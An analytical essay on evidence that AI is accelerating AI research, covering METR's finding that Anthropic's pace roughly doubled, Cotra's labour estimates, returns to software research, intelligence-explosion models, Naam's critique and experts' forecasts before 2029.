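A faster trend is also hard to tell from a single jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points every year, but one unusually successful training run adds another 14. The total for that year is 29 points, about what a doubled pace would give, and only the following year's scores would show the difference. Anthropic's most recent internal models are evidence for a faster trend because they continued the steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He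 thinks that with the public models alone, one could still have argued that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early 2026.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add, the result is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7, which is the figure Globaia reports from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

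Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would best show what limits research. Even this material might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

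Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. A doubling caused by AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which counts expected as well as observed progress. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

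Progress had already sped up once, without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time, and developers began to use more reinforcement learning. AI agents can hardly have caused the speed-up, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in February 2025. A new way of training models therefore seems to have sped up progress about as much as a year of AI assistance did later. If we multiply that 1.9-fold increase by METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, frontier models in 2026 were improving about 2.7 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023.

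### Time horizons

Time horizons, METR's other long-running measure, show a similar but more gradual change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the earlier doubling times in the table below. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
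|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 2.7 | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 estimate | 110 days | 3.3 | 10 times |

By this measure, the pace has risen about 1.7-fold since 2024, but much of the increase had happened by August 2025, before the change METR found at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the latest estimate uses new, harder tasks, on which the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

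Models did worse than people when Kinniment and colleagues had them grade philosophical arguments, which no program can check, according to Newsroom America. Tenfold yearly growth in time horizon is therefore not evidence that a model's judgement improves at a similar rate.

### How much extra labour a doubling needs

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers around tenfold to double the company's progress. The estimate involves three steps.

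The first step separates better methods from bigger training runs. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up when we count in doublings. Let m be the yearly doublings from better methods, c the yearly doublings of training compute, and s the overall speed-up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve k times as fast:

s(m + c) = km + c, so k = s + (s − 1)c/m

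If compute and methods used to contribute equally, c/m is 1, and compute multipliers must grow 3 times as fast to double overall progress. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, the multipliers must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Estimates from past language models would put k slightly higher, at about 3.4, based on required compute halving every eight months (1.5 doublings a year) and training compute growing 4.1-fold a year (about 2 doublings).

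This step assumes that a point on the index always represents the same growth in effective compute. If points have become easier to gain, for example because companies now train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, methods have improved less than calculated.

The second step estimates how much more labour it would take to improve methods this much faster. Cotra uses the production function with σ = 1 and equal weights for labour and experiment compute, and assumes that experiment compute grows no faster than before. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

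In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months at the higher pace each new one takes more work. The number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of the additional work. Cotra raises the estimate to "maybe" 10 times, without calculating this step separately, and warns that substantially more or less is plausible. She means it as an increase in speed, as if every researcher could do ten days of work in each calendar day.

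### The same sum with σ below 1

If labour can't fully replace experiment compute, a given speed-up takes more of it. Solving the production function for labour, still with α = 0.5, gives:

L = (2k<sup>ρ</sup> − 1)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

For k = 3 and ρ = −0.4, 3 to the power −0.4 is 0.644. Doubling that and subtracting 1 leaves 0.289, and raising the result to the power −2.5 gives 22. The table leaves out Cotra's third step, which would increase every figure in it.

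| How much faster methods improve (k) | Labour needed at σ = 1 | At σ = 0.83 | At σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 4.5 times | 5.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | 11 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 12 times | 22 times |

The top row applies if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is the figure when METR includes other developers' models. Using 1.4 instead of 2 reduces the labour needed from 9 times as much to about 3 times as much, a bigger change than lowering σ from 1 to 0.83.

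The weight on labour, α, matters even more. At σ = 1, the labour needed is k<sup>1/α</sup>. Cotra's range would require only 2.4 to 3.9 times the labour if α is 0.8, the value Douglas and Verstyuk took from ordinary research firms. It would require 8 to 27 times the labour if α is one-third, as AI companies' spending on salaries implies.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic staff report a similar speed-up. In October they said that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. The figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. It is also consistent with almost any value of σ in the table. With 12 times the labour, methods would improve 3.5 times as fast at σ = 1 and 2.6 times as fast at σ = 0.71. At σ = 0.5, they could never improve more than twice as fast, however much labour a company had.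 So if AI really doubled Anthropic's progress without extra experiment compute, and labour and compute have equal weight, σ is probably above 0.5.

### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies have published several measures of how much their researchers use AI, and all have grown much faster than the models' capabilities.

| Company and measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer (2021 to 2024 = 1) | 2.5 in late 2025 | 8 in the second quarter of 2026 |
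| Anthropic: share of research and development work led by Claude | 1% in March 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI: daily agent use by the heaviest tenth of users among researchers | About $1,000 in early summer 2026 | Over $7,000 by the end of August |

Anthropic calculated the share in the second row by dividing its research and development into 378 kinds of task and having Claude rate how much of each one AI did. Claude "leads" if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work before a person approves the result. No kind of task was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched employees' ratings 59 per cent of the time, whereas two employees agreed with each other 35 per cent of the time. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, though Claude is judging its own contribution.

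The share of tasks that Claude leads does not directly measure how much faster research has become. Suppose those tasks used to take 26 per cent of people's time and now take none. By Amdahl's law, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. To become ten times as fast, they would also have to do the other 74 per cent of their work at least 7.4 times as fast, including choosing what to work on. Globaia describes a similar task map from Epoch AI, in which AI typically leads in writing code and launching runs but only helps people think about research priorities and how to divide compute.

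OpenAI's spending figures measure how much AI its researchers use, not how much they get out of it. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values this use at the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the most intensive users had reached $23,000 a day by November, compared with about $4,000 per working day for someone paid $1 million a year. Yet without help the agents finished only 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and they failed 75 per cent of the time at complex programming for running models efficiently.

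Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives another measure: in mid-August, there were 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent's day may include many failed attempts, so this does not mean OpenAI had four times as much useful labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

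### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In analyzing Anthropic's code output, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, producing eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimate of how much faster research has become hardly depends on how well coding can replace other work. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers will soon have all the code they can use and spend most of their time on other things. An eightfold rise in code output then requires AI to have made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If coding is a good substitute, they will spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speed-up in coding explains the same rise in output. The table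 gives the calculation, where σ describes how easily coding replaces a researcher's other work, not how easily labour replaces compute.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding behind 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher's output at 8 times the code | Researcher's output at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
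| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times | 12 times |

The last column is included because Anthropic's code output has since risen much further. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. At that level the estimates no longer agree, so researchers' output is harder to infer from the newer figure than from the older one.

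A company's overall progress also speeds up less than its researchers do. Under Cotra's assumptions, 2.8 times the labour makes methods improve 1.7 times as fast. If better methods and bigger training runs used to contribute equally, overall progress becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. So even if every extra line of code was as useful as the old ones, eight times the code would account for about a third of the increase needed to double the pace. AI's help with other work, or some other cause, would have to explain the rest.

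The extra lines were probably less useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, which gives 2.1 times the output per researcher. If half of the remaining code has little value, such as a tool that somebody uses once, the gain falls to 1.5 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when code output was 2.5 times its old level. His central estimate is that coding agents had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

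Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much.

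### Whether programming, compute or ideas set the pace

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Programming time limited those experiments, and AI has largely removed that limit. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, which would also mean Anthropic had been short of labour.

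This is evidence against the idea that compute alone sets the pace. If σ were zero, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggested, extra labour would have added nothing. Whitfill also co-wrote METR's assessment. But even if training compute didn't grow faster, Anthropic could have increased experiment compute by giving experiments a larger share of its chips. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

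According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, though its view changed several times during the work. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A programmer who replied to Kwa described finding good product ideas as another bottleneck. Agents let the programmer's team test more ideas at lower cost, but it still found good ones about as often as before.

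AI's largest measured gains are on problems that someone else has defined. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If research consisted only of such problems, Anthropic's progress would have accelerated far more than twofold.

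Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the 64 per cent does not mean that the model has better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, but choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than thinking of a new paradigm.

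Many small improvements to known methods would be enough to produce the doubling that METR found. Anthropic writes that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, which suits Claude well. It offers no evidence that the big ideas now come more often. In the year that Anthropic's pace doubled, the agents in InnovationEval could not match one recent human method.

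People may have supplied the most important new ideas behind the acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic attributed that model's jump in capability to human efforts but would not give details. Measuring how much AI contributed to the ideas would require a list of the methods behind each new model, showing how much compute each method saved and whether a person or an AI proposed it.

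## Whether rising difficulty cancels the speed-up

Cotra's estimate of the labour behind Anthropic's doubled pace included only a rough allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The size of that effect matters because progress stays fast only if AI increases research effort faster than the problems get harder.

### Why each discovery takes more work

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists studied how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to maintain steady growth.

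Research gets harder partly because researchers can make each discovery only once. Karthik Tadepalli gives two examples from AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data. Both brought large gains that nobody can repeat. Other improvements are limited in size. If a program already uses half of a chip's top speed, better code can at most double its speed.

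Rising difficulty doesn't have to slow progress. The number of researchers working on each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Over the same period, density doubled about 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of research effort. For AI software, the same ratio is called the returns to software research, or r, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

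### The condition for acceleration

A machine that can design better machines won't necessarily start an "intelligence explosion" if each machine is much harder to design than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be such an explosion (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

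Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling needs.

| | Each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | Twice as many | 1.5 times as many |
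|---|---|---|---|
| Papers for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months for each doubling | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |

The general version uses a formula for the growth rate of software efficiency, A:

Growth rate of A ∝ E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

Here E is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growth in difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r, which is the growth rate of A divided by that of E, therefore equals λ/β. Economists can estimate r from past growth without measuring λ and β separately.

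If AI does all the research and effort rises in step with A, we can replace E with A:

Growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ − β</sup>

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

### The condition with a fixed number of chips

Effort won't rise in step with A if the company can't run more experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight and σ is 1. If experiment compute stays fixed while AI labour rises in step with A, effort grows only with the square root of A:

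Growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ/2 − β</sup>

Progress now accelerates only if r/2 is above 1. An r of 1.2 gives 0.6, so progress slows, while an r of 3 gives 1.5, so it still accelerates. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that λ is 1.

| r | Experiment compute | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Rises in step with A | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 |
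| 1.2 | Fixed | 1.26 | 30, 38, 48, 60, 76 |
| 3 | Rises in step with A | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 |
| 3 | Fixed | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 |

Rising difficulty would limit how long a burst of rapid progress lasts, but it would not prevent one. Even in the case where progress later slows, software efficiency would double about six times in the first year, a 70-fold gain. The historical estimate for language models is one doubling every eight months.

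Halving r may be too large or too small a correction. If better software reduces the compute that experiments need, as Davidson argues, the condition moves back towards r above 1. But if σ is below 1, effort eventually stops growing, and progress slows whatever the value of r.

### What past progress implies about r

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

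| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider computer vision the most relevant of these to modern AI, but even its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a very rough estimate that divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the roughly 7 per cent yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. For language models, Tadepalli cites a later estimate of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

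Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the estimates, which mainly measure how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Those estimates leave out new abilities and the gains from better tools around the model, and including either might double r. Eth and Davidson then halve their range, to between 0.5 and 2, for a world with fixed hardware. Within that lower range, progress could either slow down or accelerate explosively.

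The main weakness is that Epoch AI measured effort by counting researchers, but those researchers also had more compute every year. Suppose software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year while the number of researchers doubles once. Counting only people, r is 1.5. If experiment compute doubles twice a year and has equal weight, total effort doubles 1.5 times a year and r is 1. Holding experiment compute fixed would halve r, giving 0.5 instead of the 0.75 implied by counting only people.

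Growing compute may also have made ideas easier to find. Each larger generation of models gave researchers a new scale at which nobody had yet tried the obvious improvements. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their r already includes labour's share of research effort, so halving it to allow for limited compute would count that limit twice. They give a 60 per cent chance that progress would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated AI research. This figure adds no evidence beyond the range, because they treat all values in the range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and 58 per cent of that scale lies above 1, where progress accelerates.

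### How far an explosion could go

In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software efficiency then rises toward a limit, which they place between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times its starting level. Matching how efficiently people learn would provide about 10,000-fold of that gain, if the first fully automated researchers took 10<sup>28</sup> calculations to train. Their estimate of the rest is partly guesswork about how much better than people a learner could be.

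They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. These results depend as much on the initial boost and the distant limit as on r. If the boost is large enough, three years of progress can arrive before rising difficulty slows the pace.

The formula also lets an improved model start work immediately, but a company may first have to train it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement quickly approaches zero. If every round takes two months and the gains are 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold, progress is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

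Companies could use part of any gain in training efficiency to shorten their training runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company makes training 30 times more efficient. It uses a factor of three to shorten its runs, so that a two-month run takes about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. Any further cut in training time would leave less of the gain for improving the model's capability.

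### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks AI is helping to improve itself, but far too little for an explosion. He estimates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that AI does worse at real research than at benchmarks, and that even maintaining today's pace takes exponentially more resources. Some of the improvement in AI may therefore only compensate for harder problems.

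Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities:

Loop strength = r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software efficiency)

Software efficiency here is on a natural log scale, so one unit is a 2.7-fold gain. The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the loop to sustain itself.

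They then estimate how much AI has actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

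This is much less than Naam's 5 to 10, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that researchers' work is only part of research effort. The table shows the effect of both corrections.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Labour's share of research effort | Growth in effort per point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
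| 4 times | All of it | 9% | 1.8 |
| 4 times | One-half | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | One-third | 3% | 5.3 |
| 2 times | One-half | 2% | 7.1 |

Naam's range is therefore plausible if staff overestimate how much AI helps them and experiments take up much of the research effort. It doesn't require ideas to be unusually hard to find, since r is 1 in every row.

Naam also draws evidence from the length of the tasks that AI can handle inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid self-improvement, are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. OpenAI's figure also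 grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the extrapolation predicts.

This is good evidence against using benchmark time horizons to predict when AI will do whole research projects. It is weaker evidence about the speed-up, because a researcher can save a lot of time by giving AI hundreds of short tasks.

### What METR's findings do to that estimate

Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of acceleration. In November METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so his argument needs revising on that point, at least for Anthropic. But the pace can double without the loop sustaining itself.

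Suppose the loop has strength G, while human researchers and chips keep growing at their usual rates. One unit of progress makes AI better at research, which produces another G units. Those produce G<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If G is below 1, the total settles at:

Overall speed-up = 1 + G + G<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − G)

A loop half as strong as it needs to be to sustain acceleration would therefore double the pace of progress, and the pace would then stay constant.

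| Basis | Overall speed-up | Loop strength | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's upper figure | 1.1 times | 0.10 | 10 |
| Naam's lower figure | 1.25 times | 0.20 | 5 |
| METR's figure for all developers, if AI caused all of it | 1.4 times | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| AI's estimated contribution at Anthropic | 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 |

If METR is right and the faster pace lasts, Naam's estimate is probably too pessimistic by a factor of two or more. His conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself still holds in every row.

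The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, which is doubtful after only a year. Some of the speed-up may come from a one-off change, such as moving chips from other uses to AI agents. A company can't repeatedly increase agents' share of its compute 100-fold. The evidence also comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in appearing to move fast. Salvaggio notes that it was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

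But the loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If G rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the pace would go from two to four times its old level, and at 0.9 it would reach ten times. Progress could therefore become extremely fast before the loop became self-sustaining.

### Which input runs short first

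Cunningham and colleagues name several inputs that could run short as AI takes over more of the research: human judgement, experiment compute, chips for running AI researchers, data, and training compute. They don't rank these inputs, because AI companies haven't published how much they spend on each. They expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which would produce growth spurts.

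For example, suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half of the compute. AI learns to run one of them with a thousandth of the compute, perhaps because a program can check the results. The whole run then needs about half as much compute. Progress looks explosive during the improvement, but the spurt ends because nearly all of the remaining compute goes to the process that AI can't improve.

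Tadepalli separates two ways AI can add to research: capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Most earlier models combined the two, which would mean that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on two measures: how cheap AI is to run and how many tasks it can do. If AI only becomes cheaper, progress is limited by the tasks that only people can do, and if it only takes on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

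To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks, assuming that research work has a similar mix of lengths. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation uses a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months). METR's newer figure of 3.6 months would raise the result to about 4.1.

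Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli got this figure by combining four estimates of how fast efficiency improves and dividing the result by the growth of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing each estimate separately by the same staff growth shows how much the estimates differ.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
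|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Training language models | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Training language models, without scale-dependent gains | 1.09 times | 0.1 |

Only the first row measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, but it covers a short period and a small set of models. The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who expects an explosion on fixed hardware, because gains that appear only in larger training runs would no longer add to progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute, and that they might find other methods if compute stopped growing.

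Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1, and in 80 per cent, efficiency had the lower return. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency probably has the lower return is more robust.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which could run short sooner than either. If experiments had half the weight, efficiency returns of 1.07 would fall to about 0.5, and progress would slow. The model also leaves out the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any person, which could speed up progress by getting more from every experiment.

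### Forecasts for the years before 2029

Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier forecasts. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Such a system wouldn't necessarily cause an explosion, since its successor might be only slightly better and much harder to improve.

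In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 per cent, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20 per cent.

Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on how far AI can improve itself with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this self-improvement to continue through many tenfold gains. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot once that happens, though he isn't certain.

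The estimates of r can't settle this disagreement. Davidson and Houlden's range is consistent with both an explosion and a slowdown, and the low end of Tadepalli's efficiency estimates would support Erdil's view. In practice companies will keep buying chips, which supports Kokotajlo's case, because experiments and training runs could grow while AI improved the software. But three years is a short time to build data centres, so any explosion before 2029 would have to come mostly from software.

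They also seem to differ about missing ideas. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once automated researchers have sped up research. That works only if AI can automate research without the missing ideas. If it first needs better judgement or continual learning, people will have to supply those before the loop can start. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, which leaves much more time to overcome such obstacles.

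Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's view during the autumn. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In his reply to critics, Patel argues that AI can be poor at most jobs and still be good at AI research. He expects such a system to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to gain the abilities it lacked as a result.

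Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil gave separate probabilities for compute, difficulty and missing ideas, but modest disagreements about each could explain the gap. Suppose an explosion before 2029 requires that AI automates research in time, that the available compute supports enough experiments, and that AI labour grows faster than difficulty. Giving each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, produces an overall probability of 51 per cent, while giving each step 59 per cent produces about 20 per cent. METR's findings at Anthropic are a reason to raise the first estimate. They are much weaker evidence about the other two, because Anthropic was still adding people and chips while its progress sped up.
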